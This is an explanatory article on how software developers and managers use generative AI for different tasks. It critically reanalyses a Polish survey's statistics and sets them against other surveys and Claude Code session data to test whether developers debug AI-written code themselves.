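# How developers and managers use generative AI for different tasks, and why

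## Developers, managers and what counts as using AI for a task

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or program code in response to a request. In software companies, developers, who mainly build and maintain software, use it mostly on code, while managers, who direct people or projects, use it more for documents and plans. *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI* (Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues, 2024) reported this pattern early, based on interviews with 13 developers, designers, data scientists and managers. The developers typically used AI to work on source code, while the managers used it to help organise workshops and fill PowerPoint slides. Because the study interviewed only 13 people, all of whom already used the tools and were recruited through Slack, it can illustrate the difference but not measure it. Measurement requires larger surveys, such as a Polish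 one that compared developers and managers directly, and records of what people type into the tools. The results of both depend on how researchers define a manager, separate one task from the next, and decide what counts as using AI.

### One feature, from request to release

Suppose customers of an online shop keep asking to cancel orders that have not yet shipped, and the shop has no button for it. Planning starts with deciding whether the button is worth building and which other work it should come before. It also covers dates, budget and who does the work. Usually a product manager makes the first decision, and a project manager or team leader handles the rest.

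Specification is writing down what the software must do. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's 2024 reference work on software engineering, describes its purpose as recording requirements so that people can remember and communicate them. Here, the specification might say that a customer can cancel an order until the warehouse prints the shipping label, and that the shop refunds the original payment method. Either a product manager or a developer may write this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a US government profile updated in August 2026, lists analysing users' needs first among a developer's duties.

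The next step is writing the code. Strictly, code generation means having AI write new code from a description or from the surrounding code; without AI, this step is just programming. The Bureau distinguishes developers, who design a program, from programmers, who write it, though it acknowledges that some developers write the code themselves. Everyday usage mostly ignores the distinction. Optimisation means making working code run more efficiently. For example, a developer might optimise the cancellation page if it takes four seconds to load because it searches the customer's whole order history.

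In code review, someone, normally another developer, reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. A careful reviewer might notice that a customer could cancel someone else's order by changing the order number in the web address.

Testing means running code on cases where the right answer is known. A test case specifies the inputs, the conditions and the expected outcome. For example, a customer who pays with a gift card and cancels one minute before the label prints should get the money back on the gift card. Nobody can run every possible case, so a program that passes its tests may still contain faults. Developers commonly write small tests for their own code. Specialist testers run tests, record the defects and report them to developers, according to *Software Quality Assurance Analysts and Testers*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.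 The Bureau counted about 1.7 million developers and 188,000 testers in the United States in 2025, or about nine developers for each tester, so developers presumably do a good deal of the testing.

Debugging starts once something has gone wrong. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* distinguishes a failure, which is the wrong behaviour somebody observes, from a fault, which is its cause in the software. If the refund goes to a credit card instead of the gift card, that is a failure. The fault might be a line of code that always picks the first payment method on the customer's account. Testing exposes the failure. Developers then do most of the debugging, which means finding and repairing the fault. Release makes the finished change available to customers. Status reporting, which goes on throughout, means telling the people waiting for the button how far along it is.

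Researchers categorise tasks differently. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. They grouped code review with testing as "verification and validation", and debugging with optimisation as "maintenance". If they had counted debugging as coding, the same behaviour would have appeared as more AI use for coding and less for maintenance.

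### Four jobs that surveys call "manager"

A people manager supervises employees. My Next Move's *Computer & Information Systems Managers*, a US government careers profile, lists the job's duties in computing as directing a department's daily operations, setting priorities and deadlines, and reviewing project plans. VaView's *Computer and Information Systems Managers* also lists hiring and supervising staff and preparing progress reports.

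An executive directs a company or a large part of it. EBSCO's *Computer and Information Systems Manager* places the chief technology officer, an executive who assesses which new technologies would benefit the organisation, in the same occupation as the manager who assigns and reviews programmers' work. The two probably do quite different work and ask an AI system for quite different things.

A project manager looks after a project's schedule, budget and coordination, but doesn't necessarily manage people. In *Project Management Specialists*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics classes the job as a business specialism rather than as management, and reports that 22% of the people in it work in construction. O*NET OnLine lists IT project managers separately, in the same family of occupations as software developers, and includes Scrum Masters (people who organise the work of a team that builds software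 in short cycles) among them. The Bureau also notes that developers who supervise a software project are sometimes called "IT project managers", and uses the same title for people who run a whole IT department. Someone with that title could therefore belong to any of four official occupations.

A product manager decides what the software should do and coordinates the work of building it, often without supervising anyone. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists "Product Manager", "Technical Product Manager" and "Digital Product Manager" under marketing managers, whose listed tasks include trade shows and sales forecasts. Official figures for marketing managers are therefore a poor guide to software product managers.

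Job categories in surveys of software workers are also unclear. In the sample that Giray and colleagues collected, "project/team manager" was the most common role, with 59 people, and 19 people held executive posts. The "project/team manager" category would cover both a team leader with five direct reports and a planner with none. Respondents could also pick several roles, so someone who both codes and manages may appear as a developer and as a manager. If a survey of this kind finds managers using AI to write code, some of them may be developers who also hold a manager title.

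### What "using AI for coding" has meant

AI tools for software work come in three main forms. Code completion, the first to spread, suggests the next few lines as a developer types in the code editor, and the developer accepts or ignores them. With chat, a person asks for something in ordinary language and gets an answer. Coding agents, the newest form, read files, edit code, run commands and test their own work over many steps.

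In the workflow that the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* described in 2024, a programmer outlined a function or described it in comments, a language model filled in the details, and the programmer reviewed the result and integrated it into the project. The people Ulfsnes and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their complaints included poor integration with their other tools, output that needed more work, and a lack of information from after 2021. Using AI for coding then mostly meant asking for a piece of code and doing everything else oneself.

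By September 2026, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) was describing agents that analyse requirements, make a plan, write and modify code, run tests, evaluate the results and use them to choose the next step, repeating the cycle as often as necessary. A developer can hand over the whole cancellation feature and come back to a change that has already passed a set of tests. On a questionnaire, that developer ticks the same box, "coding", as someone who asked ChatGPT for ten lines of code in 2023.

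Agents also make tasks harder to separate. One instruction may start code generation, testing and debugging, and the person who typed it may report only the code generation. Writing a specification is even harder to classify. Schieferdecker describes a practice in which agents derive plans, code and tests from the specification and then check their results against it. A product manager who writes such a specification is doing what would ordinarily count as drafting, but is also instructing the agents that produce the code.

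Older forms of AI tool stayed in use after agents arrived. Among the AI users in the survey by Giray and colleagues, 62% named ChatGPT, 15% GitHub Copilot and 8% the code editor Cursor. Product names are only a rough guide to the form of tool, since each of these products has gained new functions over time, but much of the use reported in 2025 was probably still chat.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

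Much of the economics of technology and work starts from the task rather than the job. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated work as "a series of tasks to be performed" and asked which of them a computer could do. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. A job is then a bundle of tasks that one person does. A machine can take over or speed up some of those tasks without changing the others.

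The 2003 paper divided tasks into routine ones, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine ones, for which nobody knows the rules well enough to program them. Computers replaced people in routine tasks and made them more productive in nonroutine ones. Autor and colleagues used US data from 1960 to 1998 to estimate that this process could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers after 1970. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks people did within occupations whose names stayed the same.

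Their dividing line is no longer a good guide to what machines can do. Generative AI can produce a clear project summary or a well-designed function, even though nobody can write out the complete rules for either. But the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks does not depend on where that line falls, and economists have since used the idea to model how firms regroup tasks into jobs.

O*NET OnLine lists 17 tasks for software developers, including analysing what users need, directing tests, correcting errors, preparing reports on project status and supervising programmers. It lists 21 for IT project managers, many of them about plans, budgets, milestones and meetings, and none about writing code. Both lists include status reports. A project manager who never debugs will not use AI for debugging, whatever they think of the technology. So if few managers report using AI for a task, they may be avoiding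 AI or they may simply not do that task. To tell which, researchers need to ask respondents whether they do the task.

### Four measures of use

Studies of AI at work report at least four different quantities, which writers often confuse. Some studies report the share of people who ever use AI for a task, and others report how often people use it for that task. Companies that run AI services can calculate the share of messages or sessions that concern the task. The fourth quantity is the share of working time that people spend on the task with AI.

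Ines, an invented developer, leads a small team and works 40 hours a week. Every day she pastes her notes into a chat tool in one message and gets back a short status report. On two days she gives a coding agent a piece of work, with three instructions each time, and spends five hours writing the instructions, reading the code and correcting it. One afternoon a week she uses a chat tool to look for the cause of a fault, sending 39 short messages over two hours.

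| | Status reports | Code generation | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever uses AI for it | yes | yes | yes |
| Days a week | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of her 50 messages | 10% | 12% | 78% |
| Share of her 40 hours | 1% | 25% | 5% |

By the first measure, Ines looks the same on all three tasks. Status reports are her most frequent use, but debugging accounts for the most messages and code generation for the most hours. Counting sessions instead of messages also changes the result. Five of her eight weekly sessions are for status reports, so they make up 63% of her sessions but 10% of her messages.

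The share of people who ever use AI for a task becomes less informative as the tools spread, because occasional users count as much as constant ones. Message counts give more weight to heavy users and to tasks that involve a lot of back and forth. Giray and colleagues cite an analysis of four million interactions with Anthropic's Claude in which software development predominated. Such a share can rise because more people have begun to code with the tool, or because the same people send more messages. Working time is closer to what an economist would want, but it is hard to collect, and AI's share of it can shrink because the AI works well, as when it cuts a report from an hour to five minutes. With agents, one also has to decide whether an hour counts when the agent is running and Ines is in a meeting. The table counts only her own hours.

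The survey by Giray and colleagues shows how much results can depend on which respondents are counted and how the question is worded. Of the respondents who used AI, 71% named coding or something close to it, which is about 56% of everyone surveyed. Only 6%, or around ten people, named project planning, although 59 respondents called themselves project or team managers. This isn't strong evidence that managers plan without AI, because respondents had to think of tasks unprompted and named about two each, so a use that came third to mind was likely left out. The question also covered only software engineering activities, so a manager who had AI draft a staff appraisal or slides would have had no reason to mention it.

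## A survey that compared developers with managers directly

In *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development*, Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski (2025) surveyed developers and managers in Poland about what they used generative AI for, and tested whether the two groups differed. Developers were more likely to use it to generate, optimise, review and test code, while managers were more likely to use it for project management and internal technical drafting. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They had 68 usable responses, and the evidence for some of the six differences is much weaker than for others.

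### From three interviews to a questionnaire

Bonin and colleagues began by interviewing two senior technical specialists and one software development manager, rather than with a hypothesis about roles. They looked for recurring themes in the transcripts, then read the existing research on those themes. This gave them five subjects: personal productivity, organisational efficiency, how far organisations had adopted AI, business strategy, and effects on the job market. Twelve people tested a first version of the questionnaire and pointed out unclear questions and answer options. The final version was in Polish and English, and the survey covered only Poland.

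Much of the questionnaire asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The comparison of developers and managers is based on which tasks they reported using AI for. The result for each task is the share of people who ever use AI for it, not how often they use it.

None of the study's six research questions is about roles. They cover the most common uses of AI, adoption, productivity, efficiency, job security and barriers. The comparison of developers with managers was therefore probably exploratory rather than planned in advance. This matters because comparing two groups on enough tasks will produce some differences by chance.

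Bonin and colleagues published while they were still collecting answers, and left a full account of their method for a later paper. They do not report how they recruited respondents, when the survey ran or exactly how they worded the questions. By contrast, Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) published their questionnaire along with their results in *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*. They surveyed 109 people between April and August 2025, recruited through industry contacts and LinkedIn. The sample is not random, but knowing how respondents were recruited at least lets readers guess the direction of its bias.

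### Who answered

The Polish survey drew 96 completed questionnaires, but Bonin and colleagues removed 28 because the respondents did not work in IT or software development. Of the remaining 68 people, 94% were men, which leaves about four women. Women make up roughly 18% of IT professionals in Poland, according to Eurostat figures the paper cites. About 60% of respondents had a master's degree, and 81% were between 25 and 44. A sample of this size is not unusual for the field. At the same conference, Pawełoszek (2025) presented a survey of 62 software professionals in *Benefits and Challenges of Generative AI in Software Development*.

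Respondents were classed as either "software engineer/developer" or "manager/executive". The second category combines people managers with executives, and it is unclear where a project or product manager with no staff would have gone. Small firms make the two roles harder to separate. About 38% of respondents, or roughly 26 people, worked in micro organisations, which usually have fewer than ten employees. The head of a five-person software firm may well write code every day and still choose "manager/executive". If several respondents were like that, the survey would understate how much developers differ from managers who only manage.

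Of the 68 respondents, 66 used generative AI at work, compared with roughly four in five in the international survey by Giray and colleagues, possibly because people who use AI were keener to answer a questionnaire about it. With only two non-users, managers' lower use of AI on code can hardly come from managers who avoid AI altogether. It could still come from managers who do not work on code, and Bonin and colleagues do not report asking respondents which tasks were part of their jobs.

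ChatGPT was the most popular tool, followed by GitHub Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini. Bonin and colleagues presented the paper in Belgrade in early September 2025, so the respondents answered before then and were probably describing chat and code completion more than coding agents.

### How the test works

Bonin and colleagues compared the groups with a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from what one would expect if the groups did not differ. They do not report how many respondents were in each role, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 22 of 34 developers and 12 of 34 managers used AI to generate code. Together, that is 34 of 68 people, or half. If role made no difference, one would expect 17 people in each group to use it and 17 not to.

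Each of the four counts (users and non-users in each group) is 5 away from the expected 17. The test squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the four results, which gives 4 × 25/17 = 5.88. A larger total means the counts are further from what we would expect if role made no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a total at least this large if role made no difference. Here it is .015, which is below .05, the conventional threshold for calling a result "significant".

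With so few people, one or two answers can determine whether the difference is statistically significant. If 21 developers and 13 managers had used AI to generate code, chi-squared would fall to 3.76 and p would rise to .052, just above the .05 threshold.

The test's p-value is also less reliable when expected counts are low. A common rule of thumb is that each should be at least five. If only 14 of the 68 were managers and 30% of the sample used AI for a task, the expected number of managers using it would be 4.2. Nobody outside the study can check whether this happened without the group sizes.

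### Six differences and their size

A p-value depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the difference, so it is a poor measure of size. A better measure is phi, the square root of the ratio of chi-squared to the number of respondents. For two groups and a yes-or-no answer, phi runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). By a common convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Bonin and colleagues report chi-squared and p, so the phi values below are calculated from their figures, assuming that each test included all 68 respondents.

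| Task | More common among | Chi-squared | p | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | developers | 9.771 | .002 | 0.38 |
| Project management | managers and executives | 6.776 | .009 | 0.32 |
| Testing and quality assurance | developers | 5.664 | .017 | 0.29 |
| Code optimisation | developers | 4.889 | .027 | 0.27 |
| Code generation | developers | 4.267 | .039 | 0.25 |
| Internal technical drafting | managers and executives | 4.080 | .043 | 0.24 |

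In the invented case, phi is 0.29, and the gap between the two groups is also 29 percentage points (65% of developers against 35% of managers). The two figures match when the groups are equal in size and half of all respondents use AI for the task. On those assumptions, the survey's actual phi values would correspond to gaps ranging from about 24 points for internal technical drafting to 38 points for code review. If only 14 of the respondents were managers, the same phi values would correspond to larger gaps of about 30 to 47 points.

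These differences are sizeable, but the estimates are very imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for phi runs from 0.01 to 0.46 for code generation, and from 0.15 to 0.57 for code review. The true difference in code generation could be negligible or close to large. The estimates are also probably too high on average, because with 68 people a difference is only significant if the estimated phi is about 0.24 or more. A true phi of 0.15 would therefore either be missed or be overestimated. Four of the six results are near that threshold, between 0.24 and 0.29.

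In both groups, the two most common uses of AI were learning and what Bonin and colleagues call copywriting, which covers emails, reports, presentations and other written content. Neither use differed significantly between the roles. This qualifies the idea that managers use AI more for drafting. In this survey, managers used it more only for drafting internal technical documents, and that difference was the smallest of the six.

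But "no significant difference" is a weak finding in a sample this small. If we assume again that the groups were equal in size and that half of all respondents used AI for a task, the true gap would have to be about 34 percentage points, say 67% against 33%, for a survey of 68 people to detect it four times out of five. The survey could easily miss a gap of 15 or 20 points in copywriting. The same caution applies to debugging. Bonin and colleagues also found no significant difference there, and they infer from this that developers generate code with AI and then debug it themselves.

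### Correcting for the number of tests

With a threshold of .05, a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. Bonin and colleagues name nine tasks in their results: the six in the table, plus copywriting, learning and debugging. They also refer to "all other tasks", so their list must have had at least eleven. If the roles did not differ on any of eleven tasks, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43%.

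The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With nine tests, a result needs a p-value below .0056. Only code review passes, at .0018 before rounding. It would pass even if the questionnaire had listed 28 tasks.

Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of making even one false claim. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected proportion of claims that are false, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of .05 multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. The result with the largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, and so does every result with a smaller p-value.

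| Task | p | Threshold with nine tests | Threshold with eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | .0018 | .0056 | .0045 |
| Project management | .0092 | .0111 | .0091 |
| Testing and quality assurance | .0173 | .0167 | .0136 |
| Code optimisation | .0270 | .0222 | .0182 |
| Code generation | .0389 | .0278 | .0227 |
| Internal technical drafting | .0434 | .0333 | .0273 |

With nine tests, the results for code review and project management remain significant, but with eleven or more, only the code review result does. Some of the margins are tiny: testing misses its threshold by .0006 with nine tests, and project management misses by about .0001 with eleven. Whether we believe the project management result shouldn't depend on whether the questionnaire had ten tasks or eleven.

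The corrections limit which individual differences the survey can establish on its own, but the overall pattern still does not look like luck. If role made no difference, nine tests would produce about 0.5 false positives on average. Bonin and colleagues found six significant results, all in the direction one would expect from the two jobs. These are not six independent pieces of evidence, because the four coding results may largely reflect the fact that some managers do not work on code. The survey is fairly good evidence that developers and managers use AI for different things, but much weaker evidence that the roles differ more on testing than on code generation, for example, or that they differ at all on internal technical drafting.

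All of these calculations treat the 68 people as a random sample of Polish software workers, so they account only for chance in who answered. If the researchers mostly reached people they knew, or people enthusiastic about AI, the results could be off in ways that p-values don't reflect. There is also little basis for extending the percentages to other countries or to women.

### Correlations that do not match

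The paper's best-known figures are probably those in its abstract, which concern jobs and efficiency rather than roles. Bonin and colleagues combined the agree-or-disagree answers into five scores and calculated the correlations between them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The abstract of the conference version reports a correlation of .549 between an organisation's adoption of AI and its employees' worries about job security. In the paper's table, however, .549 is the correlation between job insecurity and business strategy, and the correlation between job insecurity and adoption is .403.

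The adoption score measures how extensively an organisation uses generative AI now, whereas the business strategy score measures its willingness to invest in AI and prioritise it in future. If the table is right, people's worries about their jobs are more closely related to their employer's plans than to the AI already in place. Bonin and colleagues' abstract in the Association for Information Systems' online library adds to the confusion. It gives .591 for adoption and job security, and .363 for adoption and efficiency, where the conference version has .470. The researchers may have calculated the two sets of figures at different stages of data collection.

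It is also unclear how many people's answers the correlations are based on. With 68 people, a correlation of .403 would be significant at the .001 level, but the table marks it as significant only at .05. Taken together, the correlations and their marked significance levels imply a sample of between 33 and 38, about half the respondents. But the percentages that Bonin and colleagues report for barriers to adoption, such as the 64.2% who named inaccurate outputs, fit a total of 67 people. Many respondents may have skipped some of the agree-or-disagree questions.

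This makes the number of people included in the six chi-squared tests uncertain, but it doesn't show an error in the comparison of roles, which used different answers. If the number was nearer 36 than 68, the p-values would stay the same, but phi would range from about 0.34 to 0.52, and low expected counts would be a more serious problem.

### What a larger survey would need

Bonin and colleagues said they would broaden the sample and publish a fuller study, but none appears to have come out by December 2026. ISD2026's *Program* (2026), the schedule for the following year's conference, includes a poster on generative AI adoption and perceived risk in a region of Poland, but nothing in the poster's title connects it to this survey.

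If the true phi for code generation is 0.25, a follow-up survey would need about 125 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, or about 215 with a Bonferroni correction for eleven tasks. Reporting how many developers and managers took part, and what percentage of each group used AI for each task, would require no extra respondents.

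## Do developers generate code with AI and debug it themselves?

Bonin and colleagues suggested from their survey that developers tend to have AI write the first version of some code and then debug it by hand, rather than the reverse. Their comparison of developers with managers does not support this. Other surveys support the weaker claim that, until at least 2025, developers used AI more for writing code than for debugging it. But many developers also debugged with AI, and coding agents can now test and repair the code they write.

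### Comparing groups and comparing steps

The argument that developers generate code with AI and debug it themselves relies on two findings. Developers were more likely than managers to use AI to generate code, and the two groups did not differ significantly in using it to debug. The conclusion doesn't follow, because these findings compare developers with managers, not the same developers' use of AI for the two tasks.

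Suppose, hypothetically, that the 68 respondents were 45 developers and 23 managers, and that the same 36 developers (80%) used AI both to generate code and to debug. Among the managers, 12 (52%) used it to generate code and 16 (70%) to debug, perhaps because they looked into faults in other people's code more often than they wrote their own. The chi-squared test would find a significant difference between the groups in code generation (p = .017) but not in debugging (p = .34). Both premises would be true, yet every developer who generated code with AI would also debug with it.

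The second premise is also weaker than it sounds, because a survey this small can easily miss a real difference. If 60% of developers and 40% of managers among all Polish software workers used AI to debug, the true gap would be 20 percentage points. In a survey of the assumed 45 developers and 23 managers, the observed gap would have a standard error of about 12.6 points, so it would have to exceed about 25 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant. The survey would therefore detect the difference only about 36% of the time. Splitting the same 68 respondents equally between developers and managers would raise that to only 39%.

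Bonin and colleagues report only that the result for debugging was not significant. With 68 respondents, that means phi was below about 0.24, compared with 0.25 for code generation. Developers' lead over managers in using AI might therefore be almost as large for debugging as for code generation, even though only the code generation result was significant.

The lack of a detected difference in debugging is still slight evidence for the claim. Developers used AI more than managers did for four other coding tasks, so they would probably have done so for debugging too if they had relied on it heavily. The evidence is only slight because the test would miss a 20-point gap nearly two times in three.

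Another problem is that respondents reported which tasks they used AI for, not what they did with any particular piece of code. A developer whose AI-written function fails could fix it by hand, paste the error message into ChatGPT, or ask for a new version. In the last case, AI has fixed the function, but the developer may well remember it as code generation.

### What the ranking of uses can support

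Bonin and colleagues could make a better argument by comparing the two tasks. In their survey, code generation was the third most common use of AI, while debugging was in the lower half of the list.

If more people use AI to generate code than to debug it, then more people must use it to generate code but not to debug than the reverse, which is close to what Bonin and colleagues concluded. Suppose 60% of people use AI to generate code and 40% use it to debug. Anyone who does both counts towards both totals, so those who only generate outnumber those who only debug by 20 percentage points, however much the two groups overlap.

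However, the ranking doesn't show how common that pattern is. In this example, the share of people who generate code with AI but never debug with it could be from 20% to 60%. At the lower end, two thirds of those who generate code with AI also debug with it. The ranking also combines developers with managers.

### How often developers debug with AI

The best support for the claim comes from a survey in Germany, in which Felder and colleagues asked 109 people, 62% of them developers, how often they used AI for each of seven development tasks. Of these respondents, 70% used it at least a few times a week for code completion and snippets, 36% for bug fixing and 25% for testing.

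Part of that difference could arise because developers spend less time debugging than writing code. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, studied 22 developers at two Californian sites of SAP, a German business software company. The developers estimated that in a normal week they spent 29% of their time writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Debugging took about half as much time as writing code, and running tests about a third as much. Regular AI use for these tasks in the German survey followed nearly the same proportions, which is roughly what we would see if developers used AI equally readily for each task when it came up. The match may be a coincidence, since both samples are small and many developers probably debug several times a week anyway.

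The SAP developers also rated how much they used AI for different tasks, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a great extent"). The three highest averages were 3.18 for writing code, 3.14 for writing and running tests, and 3.0 for debugging, well ahead of summarising at 1.73. Writing code and debugging would have tied if four of the 22 people had rated debugging one point higher. All 22 worked for one company and had volunteered for a study of AI tools, so the ratings may be unusually high, but that would not explain why debugging rated almost as high as writing code.

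Felder and colleagues used a statistical method to sort their 109 respondents into two groups by how often they used AI on the seven tasks. The 46 heavier users used it more for both code generation and bug fixing. This is some evidence against the idea that people who generate a lot of code with AI generally do the debugging themselves.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs much larger surveys. According to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 82% of the respondents who used AI in 2024 used it for writing code and 57% for debugging. The next year's survey, *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), asked whether people did each task "mostly" or "partially" with AI. It found that 59% wrote code partially with AI and 17% mostly with AI. For debugging or fixing code, the figures were 47% and 21%.

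Those 2025 percentages can't be added together, because the "partially" figures are shares of 20,991 people and the "mostly" figures are shares of 11,202. In numbers of people, about 14,300 used AI at least partly to write code, and about 12,200 used it at least partly to debug. More people used AI for most of their debugging (about 2,300) than for most of their code writing (about 1,900). We would expect the opposite from Bonin and colleagues' conclusion.

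Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) found that 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, and 61% used it to debug. *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), from Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found a larger gap in October 2025. Of its 1,149 respondents, 90% reported using AI to help develop new code and 65% to debug. Sonar's question also covered use by the respondent's team or company, which probably raised both figures.

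| Survey | Who counts as a user | Writing code | Debugging | Debugging as a share of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2024 | anyone who used AI for the task | 82% | 57% | 70% |
| Felder and colleagues, 2025 | used AI for the task at least a few times a week | 70% | 36% | 51% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | did the task partly or mostly with AI | 14,300 people | 12,200 people | 85% |
| Sonar, 2025 | they or their team had used AI for the task | 90% | 65% | 72% |
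| Stack Overflow, 2026 | anyone who used AI for the task | 67% | 61% | 91% |

In all five surveys, more developers use AI to write code than to debug it, but the size of the gap varies widely. It is widest in the German survey, perhaps because that survey measured regular use rather than any use.

In Stack Overflow's surveys, debugging seems to catch up between 2024 and 2026. This may be real, but the questions changed each year. In 2026 the option for writing code covered only familiar areas, which would leave out some users. The debugging option was broader than before: Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives its wording as "debugging, troubleshooting, or refactoring", where refactoring means reorganising working code without changing what it does. Both changes would narrow the gap even if nobody had changed how they worked. (Ardan Labs,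 a training and consulting company, gives slightly higher figures from the same survey, 69% and 64%, but the ratio is almost identical.)

Anyone can take Stack Overflow's survey, and the company finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. As Our World in Data (2026) points out, respondents are not a random sample of developers. Self-selection probably affects the survey's estimate of overall AI use more than the comparison between two tasks, since the same people answer about both.

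### Why debugging was harder to hand over

Before agents were common, AI tools were worse at debugging than at writing code. In Sonar's survey, 55% of users rated AI very or extremely effective at helping with new code, compared with 44% for debugging.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues observed something similar when they gave the SAP developers short tasks in coding, debugging, testing, documentation, summarising and brainstorming. Half the developers used GitHub Copilot in the first session, and all used it in the second. Across both sessions, the debugging tasks took significantly longer than the coding tasks, and developers were less likely to complete them. Copilot's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the tools were fairly old. The result also includes developers working without Copilot, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

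The developers preferred code completion for small, simple changes and chat for debugging. Chat can take in more of the surrounding code and explain its answer.

Finding a fault often requires reading code far from where the failure appears. Suppose again that the online shop refunds a credit card instead of a gift card. A chat tool that has only the cancellation code might add a special rule for gift cards. That would fix this refund, but the fault is in the code that picks a payment method, so it would still affect every other part of the shop that uses that code. Slightly more than half of the people Felder and colleagues surveyed said AI's inability to grasp a whole project was a very or extremely serious challenge. One respondent complained that in complex projects AI focused on symptoms rather than underlying problems.

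When Brandebusemeyer and colleagues asked the SAP developers which parts of the job they most wanted AI to help with, root cause analysis came second, after generating tests. If the developers did debug by hand, it was more likely because the tools weren't yet good enough than because they liked debugging.

### Repairing code that AI wrote

Most of these figures cover debugging in general, but the claim is only about faults in AI-written code, for which there is less evidence.

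Felder and colleagues interviewed 18 developers, project managers and chief technology officers before designing their survey. The interviewees consistently described a shift from writing code to reviewing and debugging what AI had written. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the workflow Bonin and colleagues proposed. The survey that followed also suggests a drawback to this shift. While 76% of respondents said AI had made their own work faster, only 40% said it had made bug fixing more efficient, and 39% saw no change. One respondent said fixing bugs now took longer "because you are not fixing your own code".

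In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had run into AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said debugging AI-generated code was more time-consuming. The 45% figure probably understates the problem among regular users, because 24% of those who answered said they did not use AI tools regularly. If none of that group complained about debugging, the figure for everyone else would be 59%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (January 2026) repeated the 45% figure, but respondents had answered in 2025, when only 31% of them used agents.

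These answers establish that people spend time dealing with faults in AI-written code, but not that they do it without AI. Someone could find debugging AI-written code slow while using AI throughout, for example by repeatedly pasting errors into a chat window until the program works. Neither survey asked how people fixed the code, which researchers would have to ask to support the claim.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tang and colleagues tracked the eye movements of developers checking and repairing code from a language model. Developers who knew that AI had written the code debugged it differently and had a heavier mental workload than those who didn't know.

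By 2026, people seem to have found AI about as useful for repairing code as for writing it. Ardan Labs reports that around 75% of Stack Overflow's respondents rated it useful or very useful for implementation, and 73% for debugging and refactoring. Sonar found an 11-point gap the previous October, but it asked about effectiveness instead.

### Sessions spent fixing code in Claude Code

Surveys rely on people's memory of what they used AI for, a problem that usage logs avoid. The largest relevant set of logs comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

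An AI model read the transcript of each session and chose which of nine kinds of work best described what the session was trying to accomplish. Anthropic combines some of the nine in its overall figures:

| Purpose of the session | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software, such as deploying, configuring or monitoring it | 17% |
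| Planning a change or understanding an existing system | 14% |
| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code or coordinating other agents | 5% |

Sessions for fixing code were about as common as sessions for building something new. If people generally had AI write their code and then debugged it by hand, sessions for fixing code should be much rarer. This is the most direct evidence against the claim, at least for people using a coding agent.

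This evidence isn't conclusive. Not everyone in the sample was a developer, although computing occupations were the largest group among the roughly 70% of sessions where the model could infer an occupation. People, rather than AI, presumably wrote some of the broken code. A model also assigned the labels. In Anthropic's main check on them, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. But fixing and building both involve code changes, so this check doesn't test how well the model tells them apart.

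Over the seven months, the share of sessions for fixing code fell from 33% to 19%. Several explanations for this are more plausible than people going back to debugging code themselves.

The simplest explanation for the drop in fixing code is that people started using Claude Code more for other things. Operating software grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing documents and analysing data together grew from about 10% to 20%. Among the remaining sessions, the share spent fixing code fell from about 43% in October to 32% in April. If that share had stayed at 43%, fixing code would have fallen to about 26% of all sessions, rather than 19%. So growth in other kinds of work accounts for roughly half of the fall.

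The mix of users also changed, which could explain some of the rest. Outside software, the fastest-growing occupations in Anthropic's sample were management, sales and law. A sales manager making a small tool from scratch has less old code to repair than a developer maintaining a ten-year-old payment system.

Another possibility is that the agent made fewer mistakes. The success rate of coding sessions rose over the period, both for people in software occupations and for others, as we would expect if the models were improving.

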